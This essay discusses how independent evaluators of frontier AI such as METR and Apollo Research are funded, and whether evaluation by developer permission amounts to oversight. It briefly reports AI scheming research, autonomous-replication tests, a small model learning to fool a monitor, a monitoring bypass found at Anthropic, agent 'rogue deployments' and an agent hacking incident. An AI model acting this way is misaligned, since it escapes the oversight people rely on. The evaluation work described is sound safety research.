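# Funding independent evaluators of frontier AI models

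## What outside evaluators do and who pays them

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023 but is well behind the frontier today. Only a few companies train such models, among them Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. People who work on AI safety usually call these companies developers. Developers test their own models and publish accounts of the results. Outside evaluators are separate organisations that run their own tests or judge whether a developer's safety claims are well supported. The two best known are METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and Apollo Research, which began in London in 2023.

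Most of this work concerns severe harm rather than everyday faults such as wrong answers. METR studies whether developers are on track to lose control of the most advanced AI agents, which are models that can take actions on a computer as well as produce text. Apollo focuses on scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, tests how much models can help someone do dangerous work in biology. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, builds open tools for examining how models behave and what goes on inside them. Governments also test frontier models through institutes such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

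### What an evaluation measures

The simplest kind of evaluation tests whether a model can do something dangerous. METR's predecessor, a small team called ARC Evals, began by testing for autonomous replication, meaning whether an AI system could keep itself running on a cloud server, obtain money and computing power, and use them to make more copies of itself. In the procedure ARC Evals described, software repeatedly prompts the model for its next action, and the model can run code on a remote server, see the result, control a web browser and reason in writing. The researchers give it a task, such as installing the best available open-source language model on the server. They carry out any proposed action that is safe and legal and send back the output, but they simulate the result of any action that could do harm. For example, if the model tries to email a stranger, the email goes to a researcher,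 who writes the reply.

The researchers also watch where the model gets stuck and adjust its instructions slightly to see whether it then succeeds. A model can fail because the test was set up badly, not only because it lacks the ability, and a test that understates its ability gives false reassurance. ARC Evals found that even the most capable public models of the time could not complete fairly basic steps towards replication. It also warned that its tests were not yet robust, partly because it had not given the models extra training to overcome their weaknesses.

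METR later developed a more general measure, the time horizon. This is the estimated length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a time horizon of about four minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had one of about twelve hours. Two months later, METR could say only that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview probably had a time horizon of at least sixteen hours, because its tasks do not measure reliably beyond that length. Evaluators have to keep building harder tests as models improve, and that takes staff and money whether or not a particular model turns out to be dangerous.

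From the start, Apollo Research has studied whether a model would do harm, in addition to whether it could. In its 2023 launch announcement, Apollo said it worried most about a model that appears to share its developers' aims but secretly does not. Testing for this directly is hard and might itself be risky, so Apollo proposed testing the components of deception separately, such as whether the model has goals, can reason about how to reach them, and understands the situation it is in. Apollo compared this to pointing out that someone has enough uranium for a bomb but cannot build one.

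Apollo also planned to pair such behavioural tests with interpretability, the study of the computations inside a model. It expected sufficiently capable models to be able to fool every behavioural test. Evaluators would then need "white box" access, which lets them look at a model's internal workings as well as its answers.

### From testing models to judging companies

When models were weak, the argument that they were safe could rest mostly on test results. ARC Evals gave the example of the claim that a model cannot replicate on its own, a simple claim that anyone with the model can check. Once a model has a dangerous capability, its developer needs another argument, for instance that security measures confine the model or that it reliably does what people intend. Developers now make such arguments in risk reports, their own written assessments of how dangerous their models are.

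Reviewing a risk report, unlike testing a model, means reading the developer's argument, examining the evidence behind it and judging whether the conclusion follows. METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its publications, includes five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, or sections of them, between October 2025 and November 2026. Over the same period, METR continued to test new models before their release, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and began to test safeguards. In a project METR reported in March 2026, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. Later that year, an employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, did the same at OpenAI. Both projects revealed new vulnerabilities and were close to what evaluators call embedded evaluation, in which outside staff work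 temporarily inside a developer's offices and systems.

An incident investigation examines something that has already gone wrong. In August 2026, at OpenAI's invitation, METR published an investigation of a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR looked at how the agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together. Investigators depend on records of past events, most of which the developer holds, whereas testers can produce new evidence by running a model again.

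An audit, in the strict sense, checks a company's claims or conduct against a stated standard, with a duty to report the result. Even a thorough test of a model is not an audit unless someone has decided beforehand what counts as passing and who must be told the result. People sometimes use the word for any outside evaluation, and in 2024 METR clarified that it had never meant to claim that it had audited anything or that it provided meaningful oversight. Apollo announced in 2023 that it intended to serve as an external auditor of AI companies. Both lacked a settled standard to audit against. ARC Evals considered writing voluntary safety standards and certifying companies that met them, and METR says it prototyped a way for developers to tie their planned safeguards to measured capabilities. Many developers have since adopted policies built on that idea, but each writes its own.

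### How METR and Apollo Research began

METR began as the evaluation team of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded in 2021, according to the EA Forum's *Alignment Research Center*. ARC works on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. In 2022 Beth Barnes left OpenAI, where she had done alignment research, and set up the team, known as ARC Evals. It ran largely apart from ARC's other research and soon had partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI to evaluate their models. The team called its work early-stage and experimental, and said that it had not yet completed an evaluation it considered authoritative. In September 2023 it announced that it would leave ARC, and on 4 December 2023 it became a separate nonprofit called METR.

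Apollo started with a team of eight and no charity of its own. Rethink Priorities, a research nonprofit, acted as its fiscal sponsor, receiving donations and handling legal matters on its behalf. Apollo planned to leave this arrangement after six to twelve months. It described its approach as "narrow and deep", focused mainly on deception, and ARC Evals' approach as broader and less deep. It also argued that a second team would be worth having even if both teams used the same methods, since separate teams are less likely to miss the same things.

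Apollo Research said that its first-year budget was $1.4 million short and that it could use another $7 million to $10 million well. Its founders wanted only philanthropic or public funding, so that their financial incentives would align with safety, but they kept open the option of a limited for-profit company in case donations ran short. Apollo has since become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a stated public purpose.

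### Who can pay

Donors have paid for most of the documented work. In June 2023 Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, recommended $1,535,480 for Apollo's start-up costs, slightly more than the funding gap Apollo had announced. The grant was for research on whether AI models are aligned and safe, with a focus on detecting deception (Open Philanthropy, *Apollo Research*). A larger grant for general support followed (Open Philanthropy, *Apollo Research General Support*).

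The Survival and Flourishing Fund has supported both organisations since 2023. It collects applications, and a changing group of assessors recommends grants, which donors then pay. The main donor is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Since 2025 part of the money has come as matching pledges, which the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) defines as promises to match outside donations at an agreed rate, up to a ceiling. An evaluator with a one-to-one pledge of $428,000 would have to raise the same sum elsewhere to receive all of it. The fund wants these pledges to widen the range of donors and make recipients more independent of any single donor.

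The biggest grant came through the Audacious Project, a group of philanthropists and foundations based at TED, the nonprofit behind the TED talks. The grant supported Canary, a joint project of METR and the policy research institute RAND. For the project, METR develops tests of models' ability to act on their own, while RAND works mainly on misuse. The Audacious Project's *Canary* (2024) sets a goal that by 2027 any new AI system should be able to undergo rigorous safety evaluations before its release. It gives no sum for the grant, and RAND's *Canary* mentions only a major philanthropic commitment. The figure in the table comes from the recipient, in METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), while the other figures come from the funders.

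| Date | Funder | Recipient | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | ARC Evals (now METR) | $3,247,000 |
| June 2023 | Open Philanthropy | Apollo Research | $1,535,480 |
| Second half of 2023 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | Apollo Research | $643,000 |
| After June 2023 | Open Philanthropy | Apollo Research | $2,178,700 |
| 2024 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | Apollo Research | $251,000 |
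| 2024 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | METR | $204,000 |
| October 2024 | Audacious Project | METR | about $17 million, from about $38 million for Canary |
| 2025 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | METR | $120,000, plus up to $428,000 in matching |
| 2026 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | METR | $775,000, plus up to $1,426,000 in matching |
| 2026 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | Apollo Research | $315,000 |

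Roughly four fifths of the money for Apollo in the table comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, or from Open Philanthropy, whose main funders are Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz gave $306,000 of Apollo's $315,000 in 2026. METR has a wider range of donors. It lists the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street among its supporters.

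Governments run their own institutes and also pay for some outside work. The UK's AI Security Institute is one of METR's funders, and METR earns a small part of its income from a contract to advise the European AI Office, the EU body that oversees the largest models. Public programmes can be much bigger, but they often fund neighbouring fields. For example, the AI Security Institute and its partners have put together £27 million for alignment research, which aims to build AI systems that do what people intend and only partly involves checking whether a given company has succeeded.

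The developers under evaluation could pay too, either through fees for a particular assessment or through a common fund. Apollo has taken money from such a fund. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists it as one of eleven recipients sharing more than $5 million, for a project to build monitors that detect scheming in AI agents. The Forum is the developers' industry body, and the companies started the fund with several philanthropists. METR accepts no money from AI companies, but it uses their models for free.

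Evaluators can also sell to businesses that let AI agents write their software, which have their own reasons to want warning of dangerous behaviour. Apollo Research's *About Apollo* advertises Watcher, a tool that monitors coding agents for these businesses. In 2023, Apollo named auditing, paid attempts to break a system's safeguards, and interpretability tools as possible products, but admitted that trying to maximise profits from them would create perverse incentives.

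Money has become much easier to find, at least for METR. In August 2026 METR reported commitments of around $71 million over six months, more than four times its share of the Audacious Project grant. This money can pay for researchers, computing, and the use of any model already on the market. Donors can replace funding from developers, but only developers can provide access to their unreleased models and to the internal records and staff knowledge that a risk report relies on. Apollo's founders included this condition in their first plans, which said they could help companies detect deceptive models, assuming the companies gave them some access.

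## The case for donors to fund outside evaluators

A funder's theory of change is its account of how a grant should produce its effect. For outside evaluators, the theory is that donors pay for a skilled team, the team finds out how dangerous the most advanced models are and publishes what it learns, and developers or governments then act in time to prevent serious harm. In the AXRP podcast episode *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024), Barnes said METR's basic mission was to "have the world not be taken by surprise by dangerous AI stuff happening". She said METR would work on whatever kind of evaluation mattered most to the argument that AI systems are safe.

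Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors and runs pooled funds, backed a simple version of this theory in 2023, when it recommended $220,000 for METR's predecessor. According to Giving What We Can, an organisation that recommends charities to donors, Longview thought the team had one of the most promising and direct ways to influence AI governance. The plan was to test whether models could do extremely dangerous things and, if they could, to require strong guarantees that they would not. Evaluators can do the testing but cannot require a company to act on the results, so the plan always depended on someone else having the power and the will to do so.

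### Why developers' own tests are not enough

Developers know far more about their models than anyone else, and they benefit when others believe those models are safe. Coefficient Giving's 2025 request for proposals, *Capability evaluations are not on track for the role they are expected to play*, argued that relying only on developers' internal evaluations creates a conflict of interest, because developers have "incentives to downplay model risks". Even without lying, a developer can make a model look safer than it is by choosing which tests to run, how hard to push the model and how to describe the results.

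Outsiders also find it increasingly hard to check a developer's reasoning. In a fundraising appeal for METR, Barnes wrote that developers' safety arguments were becoming more complex and more dependent on the details of how they had trained their models and built their safeguards. Anyone can try a model that is on the market, but that reveals little about its training. Developers have some reasons to be honest with themselves, since an accident could ruin them, and some to exaggerate how powerful their models are, but neither gives the public much reason to trust what they publish about safety. Funders argue this step better than any other in the theory.

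Coefficient Giving adds that outside evaluators can check whether developers' "if-then commitments" have been triggered. Experts disagree widely about what future models will be able to do, so some developers have promised to take certain measures, such as pausing training, if their models reach a stated level of ability. People with very different expectations can support such a promise, because it requires little if the ability never appears. But a developer that does all the measuring itself also decides when its own obligations begin, so the case for outside evaluators should appeal even to people who doubt that AI is very dangerous.

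### Why customers will not pay

Published evidence about AI risk is what economists call a public good, because one person's use of it leaves no less for others and nobody can shut out those who have not paid. Once METR publishes a finding, every government, company and citizen can read it for free, so each has a reason to wait for someone else to pay for the research. Even the businesses that buy Apollo's monitoring tool would gain little from paying to learn whether the AI industry as a whole is likely to lose control of its models.

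Neither METR's appeals nor Coefficient Giving's announcement states this argument explicitly, but both depend on it. Its weak point is that governments exist partly to pay for public goods. METR expects its work to directly inform how companies manage risk and how governments track it, and companies and governments could both easily afford to fund that work. The case for donors is therefore that companies should not pay and that governments will pay too little or too late. Funders mostly assume the claim about governments, and the UK's AI Security Institute is a counterexample to it.

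One reason for the companies under evaluation not to pay is that an evaluator that depends on a company's fees may hesitate to criticise it. METR tells donors that independent funding helps keep its research accurate and lets it choose the most promising projects, though it offers no comparison with evaluators that charge fees. Barnes said in her appeal that METR was open to gifts from individual employees of AI companies if they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR now refuses all gifts from employees of frontier AI companies.

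### Why pay before anyone needs the results

METR thinks governments may not have time to hire experts after they see danger coming, because "events could unfold too quickly for people to respond once danger is obvious". It argues that the world needs early warnings, ways to verify what developers are doing to reduce risk, and independent institutions that can analyse the evidence.

Teams also need time to keep their tests ahead of the models. In January 2026 METR released an expanded set of tasks for its time horizon estimates. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), written for donors and covering December to February, said that even this set was nearly saturated, meaning the best models could already do almost all of it. A government that started hiring after a crisis might spend its first year learning what an existing team already knew. The hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents gives this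 argument some support. METR could investigate within weeks because it already employed people who studied how AI agents misbehave.

Funders still have to assume that a law or a crisis will create demand for evaluators, and that the teams they have funded will then be called on. METR's answer is that it does not need to do the checking itself. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* names the science of evaluation as METR's top priority, and says METR wants governments, developers' own teams and other outside organisations to be able to use its methods. When METR received its Audacious Project grant, it planned to spend part of it helping companies, governments and other researchers run its tests. The grant can still have been worthwhile if a government institute eventually takes over the work.

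### What outsiders can study that developers would not

Outsiders can also ask questions that a developer has little reason to ask. In 2025 METR ran a randomised controlled trial in which 16 experienced open-source programmers worked on 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI tools. The programmers were slower with the early-2025 tools but believed they had saved time. A company that sells such tools would have had little reason to pay for this trial and even less to publish the result.

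METR then started a larger trial, with around 40 programmers, and found that newer models did speed up their work. However, some programmers refused to take part, or left out some tasks, because they expected AI to make the work much faster. METR warned donors that the true gain was probably larger than the measured one and that this kind of trial had become unreliable. This is useful work too, since a forecaster or a government might otherwise have relied on the numbers.

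Outside evaluators are also better placed to compare several companies, because competitors are unlikely to show each other their unreleased models. For its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to private information about how the companies used them. In its *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June, METR told donors it had concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents keep running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

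The argument that outsiders do work developers neglect is weaker for research on general methods. For example, METR studies how well one AI system can monitor another, but developers have a strong reason to study this too, because they need good monitors themselves. METR's research can still help, if only because METR publishes it, but donors should not assume that nobody else would have done it.

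The case also rests on two assumptions that get less argument. The first is that developers will show evaluators enough to reach a sound conclusion. Coefficient Giving says that evaluators already face significant limits on access and that stricter security will make these worse. It offered to fund possible solutions, including techniques that would let a developer prove a claim about a model without handing the model over, though it admitted these techniques needed significant breakthroughs. The second assumption is that someone will change a decision because of what evaluators find. METR publishes evidence "so the world can avoid catastrophic mistakes", but its appeals to donors do not explain what happens if a developer reads the evidence and changes nothing.

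### What the money has to cover

Near the end of 2025, METR told donors in its *Progress Report* (2025) that it could make excellent use of about $5 million in 2026 for each of its three main areas of work, or about $15 million in all.

- **Risk assessment** means judging whole companies at regular intervals, instead of one model at a time, and combining the results into a public estimate of the near-term risk that the industry loses control of its AI systems.
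- **Capabilities** covers longer and harder tasks for the time horizon, research on how test scores relate to real work, and trials like the one with programmers.
- **Monitoring** tests whether automated monitors can catch AI agents doing something they should not. In one experiment, a model with 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, learned to fool a monitor based on GPT-4o, which may have about 200 billion. METR wants to find out how much weaker, and therefore cheaper, a monitor can safely be than the model it watches.

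All three need people who could earn a great deal elsewhere. In her appeal for METR, Barnes called hiring excellent researchers and engineers the main constraint on publishing more and better research. METR has to compete with developers for people who understand the latest safety research, many of whom might otherwise work for those companies. Barnes added that fundraising limited hiring to some degree, because AI companies were offering rapidly rising pay. Although METR will not take developers' money, the salaries those companies offer determine much of the amount it has to raise from donors.

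By August 2026 Barnes was saying that METR could now raise the money it needed and was held back instead by a shortage of suitable people. Business Insider reported this from METR's office, and the Chinese financial news site 金融界 relayed the report in *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026). METR had 35 staff and wanted to be many times larger, but was struggling to fill jobs that paid up to $503,000 a year. The following month *METR DFIR Role* (Ottenheimer, 2026), a blog post hostile to METR, quoted an advertisement for a cyberforensics job at $402,048 to $578,583.

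These salaries are high for a nonprofit, but their cost no longer keeps METR small. Even if METR paid all 35 people the top of that range, salaries would cost about $20 million a year. The $71 million that donors recently committed would cover that for three and a half years, not counting benefits and computing. An extra million dollars probably does less for METR now than it did in 2025, unless even higher pay would attract more people. The same money may do more for a smaller evaluator that has good candidates but can't afford to hire them.

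AI has not removed the need for skilled staff either. In November 2026 METR published new results on tasks that require judgement, including one in which models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models can already do much of the programming for evaluations, so a small team can get more done than before, but people still have to decide what is worth measuring.

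### Other uses of the same money

A grant to an evaluator has to be better than whatever else the donor could fund. Academic research is usually much cheaper. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR)* records a $170,000 grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2025 to a Cornell University lab that works on responsible AI. That is less than a third of the $548,000 that METR could receive from the fund that year with matching. The eleven projects announced by the Frontier Model Forum, including one at the California Institute of Technology, shared slightly more than METR wanted for a single area of work in 2026.

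Academics can also help test unreleased models without having access to them. Open Philanthropy's earlier programme for testing AI agents paid for several public benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. The British and American government institutes used benchmarks such as Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, when they tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. This is a strong argument for donors who want better tests to fund universities. But benchmarks soon become too easy, and a research group that has published its paper may not want to keep updating its benchmark for years. Benchmarks also don't replace reviewers who can read a developer's risk report and notice what is missing.

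Donors can also fund independent measurement that depends less on developers' cooperation. In October 2026 Coefficient Giving gave $22.7 million to Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, according to Epoch AI's *Our Funding*. An earlier grant of $2.7 million paid for a public tracker of data centres. Although such work cannot show how a company supervises its own agents, it does not require any developer's consent.

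Training new researchers looks more attractive now that evaluators are short of people more than money. Donors pay for the training, though, while developers can offer the graduates the highest salaries. A safety researcher who joins a developer may do a lot of good there, with better access than any outsider and a chance to fix problems directly. But that person usually cannot publish the company's failings, so the public is no better able to check its claims. People also move from developers to evaluators, as Barnes did. Tom Cunningham, an economist who had worked at OpenAI, joined METR in 2025. METR now promises base salaries competitive with those of the top AI companies, which gives newly trained researchers a realistic alternative to joining a developer.

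Advocacy for new laws addresses the parts of the theory that evaluators cannot control, since a law could give evaluators a right to see evidence or oblige a developer to act on what they find. Longview, which directed over $50 million to more than 50 projects in 2025, funded groups that evaluate AI systems and also supported American policy advocacy, which it considered underfunded. Many grant-makers can fund only or mainly 501(c)(3) organisations, the ordinary kind of American charity, which may do only limited lobbying. A reader who replied to Barnes's appeal thought that individual donors might do more good by giving to 501(c)(4) organisations, which may lobby much more freely.

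Evaluation does not dominate the budgets of the funders that support it. *SFF 2025 Funding by Cause Area* (2025) estimates that the Survival and Flourishing Fund allocated about $29 million to AI that year, and METR's maximum award was less than 2% of that. Advocates and evaluators also need each other to some extent. A law requiring developers to test for a dangerous ability achieves little if nobody knows how to test for it, and even an excellent test may have little effect if developers are free to ignore it.

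### An illustration

Suppose a developer is about to make a serious mistake about the safety of a model. For outside evaluation to prevent it, the developer must show evaluators the evidence that reveals the problem, the evaluators must be skilled enough to recognise it, and someone must change the decision because of their report. If we assign invented probabilities of 40% to access, 50% to recognising the problem given access, and 25% to changing the decision given that finding, the chance of preventing the mistake is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.25, or 5%.

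Now a donor gives $5 million for new staff, which raises the evaluators' chance of recognising the problem from 50% to 70%. The chance of preventing the mistake rises from 5% to 7%, so each percentage point costs $2.5 million. If the evaluators have only a 10% chance of getting access, the same staff raise the chance of prevention from 1.25% to 1.75%. Each percentage point then costs $10 million, because the new researchers rarely see the evidence they need.

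| Situation | Access | Skill | Chance that a finding changes the decision | Chance of preventing the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate access | 40% | 50% | 25% | 5% |
| Moderate access, more staff | 40% | 70% | 25% | 7% |
| Poor access | 10% | 50% | 25% | 1.25% |
| Poor access, more staff | 10% | 70% | 25% | 1.75% |
| Somewhat better access, same staff | 20% | 50% | 25% | 2.5% |

When access is poor, raising it by ten percentage points does more than twice as much good as raising skill by twenty points. If METR can't find suitable people to hire, skill stays at 50% and the donation adds nothing in any of these situations.

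Access can also cap how many people are useful. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that in October 2026 Anthropic brought six METR employees into its offices and gave them company equipment and the use of internal tools. If a developer admits only six people, a seventh researcher can help from outside but cannot examine the systems directly. Anthropic also kept the right to require redactions of some sensitive findings. Redaction can lower the last factor, because governments and the public cannot act on findings they never read.

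The example oversimplifies by treating the three factors as separate. A team with a record of careful work may persuade developers to give it more access, which may partly explain why METR obtained access to four companies' internal models in 2026. If so, money for staff eventually improves access too. Evaluation may also do good without catching a mistake, if developers take more care because they know outsiders will read their arguments.

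Trials with programmers and time horizon estimates for public models do not depend on access in this way. Donors who expect developers to stay secretive therefore have more reason to pay for research on public models, or to campaign for a legal right of access, than to pay for more reviewers of risk reports.

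## The case that evaluation by permission is not oversight

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, claimed more for outside evaluators than METR had claimed for itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that developers should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. As a first step, he proposed that every developer give a team of outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access. The evaluators would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help judge its training methods as well as its finished models. He cited a precedent in banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's staff. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its competitors, and Amodei called on governments to require it of them.

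Anthropic's safety reports run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei admitted that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", a line Ball highlighted in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (2026). A sceptic can argue that the company still does much of the choosing when it picks its evaluators and decides how long they may stay.

### What a bank supervisor can do

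The comparison with banks fairly describes where the evaluators would sit. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank regulator, keeps staff permanently on site at American banks with more than $500 billion in assets. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) uses this example and others to argue for embedded evaluation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two inspectors at every nuclear plant, and American slaughterhouses may kill animals for human food only when a federal inspector is present.

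The law requires slaughterhouses to have inspectors, and a slaughterhouse that sent its inspector home would have to stop work. Anthropic could send METR home and keep training models. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, an article on how governments might oversee AI companies, describes supervision as a system in which government staff have wide discretion and powers to gather information. Evaluators invited by a company have only the powers it agrees to give them.

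Bank supervisors both produce information and impose discipline, but an embedded evaluator can only produce information. Columbia SIPA/Bank Policy Institute's *Supervision Matters* (2026), a set of slides for a conference on bank regulation, distinguishes these two functions. Supervisors produce information when they go on site and learn things that public data do not show. They impose discipline when they make a troubled bank recognise its losses sooner or restrict its payouts to shareholders, or when they close it.

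Even supervisors with legal powers often fall short. In 2023 regulators closed Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic Bank, three of the four largest banks ever to fail in the United States. *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* (Tarullo, 2026) examines whether the system works at all. Oversight in the full sense requires legal powers, but they do not guarantee that anyone will use them well.

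### Access that a developer can withdraw

Gyges (2026) replied to Amodei within days in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answering the title's question with "No." Gyges wrote that METR has "no authority over Anthropic that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion", and that its staff know Anthropic can throw them out if they do not "play nice". A bank cannot opt out of supervision in this way. Gyges thought Anthropic could at least have signed a contract giving a professional auditor enforceable powers of oversight, beyond a right to publish.

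Gyges ranked this objection last, behind METR's personal and financial ties to Anthropic, which raise a separate question about independence. But it seems the most basic of the objections, because even an evaluator with no ties to the industry would need Anthropic's permission to get access.

OpenAI has already shown how a company can weaken a voluntary promise. On 12 September its chief executive, Sam Altman, matched Amodei's pledge of employee-level access. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo, for a first phase of embedded evaluations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but judged that the arrangement did not meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI said it was honouring a different commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work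 with outside auditors or evaluators. The first phase may lead to something stronger, as Mowshowitz hoped, but nobody outside OpenAI could make the company keep its original promise.

Henry Papadatos, executive director of the nonprofit SaferAI, made a similar point about voluntary transparency and incident reporting. "What these companies are doing is good, but it's only based on their goodwill," Papadatos told Axios, adding that this was not sufficient (Curi, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, 2026). The argument also applies to evaluators, though Papadatos was not talking about them in particular. Goodwill is most likely to run out when a finding would delay an important model, which is also when outside scrutiny would be most valuable.

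Permission also affects which evaluations happen. Charnock and colleagues warn that developers who commission reviews case by case may be more willing to do so when they expect good results. A series of favourable reviews would then make the industry look better than it is, even if every review were honest. Continuous access would largely solve this problem for the companies that grant it, but not for those that never invite evaluators.

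### Thirty-five people and a company of thousands

Gyges also argued that METR is far too small, and called the plan a "fig leaf". By Gyges's estimate, few of METR's 35 or so employees worked directly on evaluating models, while Anthropic had thousands of staff. Gyges thought a wholly independent METR would still be unable even to record what Anthropic was doing.

The investigation of the Hugging Face incident gives this objection some support. According to Charnock and colleagues, the evaluators from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI instead of the two they had planned. They could not question the model involved or inspect the relevant infrastructure data directly. They had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. If a few people struggle to reconstruct one incident, they cannot monitor everything a developer's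 agents do.

But comparing headcounts is misleading. A nuclear plant with hundreds of workers may have only two resident inspectors, who can manage because they choose what to look at and have the backing of a federal agency. Small teams can also find serious faults. In METR's three-week project at Anthropic, a single employee found that changing one setting made the company's system mislabel the activity of its AI agents, so that much of it could escape monitoring. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

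The six METR employees now inside Anthropic can test some safeguards and follow up on anything odd, but they are far too few to establish that nothing has gone wrong elsewhere in the company. So Gyges is right about surveillance but mostly wrong about finding faults, which is the work donors have funded.

### False reassurance

A weak check does little harm if everyone knows it is weak. The more serious charge is that a respected evaluator lends a developer its credibility, so the public worries less and legislators see less need for a law. Evaluation would then make oversight less likely, even if each report were accurate. Gyges made this charge, writing that Amodei's proposal looked like an attempt to evade oversight and "to sabotage attempts at oversight in general". Gyges added that societies rarely let industries regulate themselves, except in fields such as film and music where government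 control would threaten free speech. This is too sweeping, because lawyers in many countries largely regulate their own profession, though usually under powers granted by statute.

After testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR concluded that real validation would require deep access to OpenAI's internal systems. In a related argument, *LLM Falling Down, Falling Down*, from the security blog flyingpenguin, objected that METR was presenting an old kind of software failure as something new. It argued that people can hold a vendor responsible for a fault everyone understands, but if experts describe that fault as novel and invisible from outside, the remedy becomes more access for the experts. On this account, evaluators have an interest in making the problem look mysterious, which makes vendors harder to hold accountable.

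There is good evidence that people mistake evaluation for something stronger. By 2024, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* had to say that nobody should consider GPT-4 or Claude "audited". Two years later, Amodei compared evaluators to bank supervisors. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the White House Accord refers to "auditors or evaluators", as if either would do.

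There is much less evidence that this confusion has weakened the demand for law. Curi reported in September that the White House wanted the industry to find ways to police itself, which fits the sceptics' argument. But the official Curi quoted argued that the companies had the most expertise and could slow their own models if they were so worried, and did not mention being reassured by evaluators. Some White House officials distrusted the existing evaluators, whom they saw as too close to the leading companies.

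Anthropic has not treated its voluntary offer as a replacement for law either. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported in June, before the offer, that Amodei wanted mandatory testing for several severe risks. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that would include testing, auditing and embedded evaluators. These proposals count against the claim that the offer was a ploy to avoid regulation. The offer may still delay legislation, because a legislator who hears that evaluators are already inside Anthropic may decide that the matter can wait.

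Evaluators can also embarrass the companies that give them access, rather than just endorse their claims. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read the private version of the report and calculated from one of the report's main indicators that the factor was 1.97, as Brinsa recounted in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

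### What the evaluators say in reply

Evaluators concede much of this. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on a developer's decisions. Apollo still considers these evaluations a good first step, and proposes that evaluators publicly try to verify or disprove developers' specific safety claims.

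*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), a personal essay by Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's Hugging Face report, argues that it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing", because developers' claims about losing control of AI are mostly too vague to prove or disprove, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. Cotra wants evaluators to first produce much more evidence, as scientists do, by forming hypotheses about risk and finding ways to test them. Shared standards could come later, and then enforcement.

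This is a strong answer to the complaint about legal powers. A supervisor needs rules to enforce, and even the professional auditor Gyges would have preferred would have had no settled standard to apply. It also offers a remedy for false reassurance, because if evaluators publish their evidence and methods, other scientists can judge for themselves and notice when an evaluator has been too friendly. Cotra accepted that developers would insist on some redactions, but thought careful readers of the Hugging Face report could interpret its findings about as well as the people who wrote it.

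The remedy depends on developers, however. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared six weeks after Cotra's essay, and Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could say so and could publish its main conclusions, but readers had to trust its judgement on the central question, which is what Cotra had hoped to avoid. The defence that evaluators supply evidence rather than assurance holds only to the extent that they can publish the evidence.

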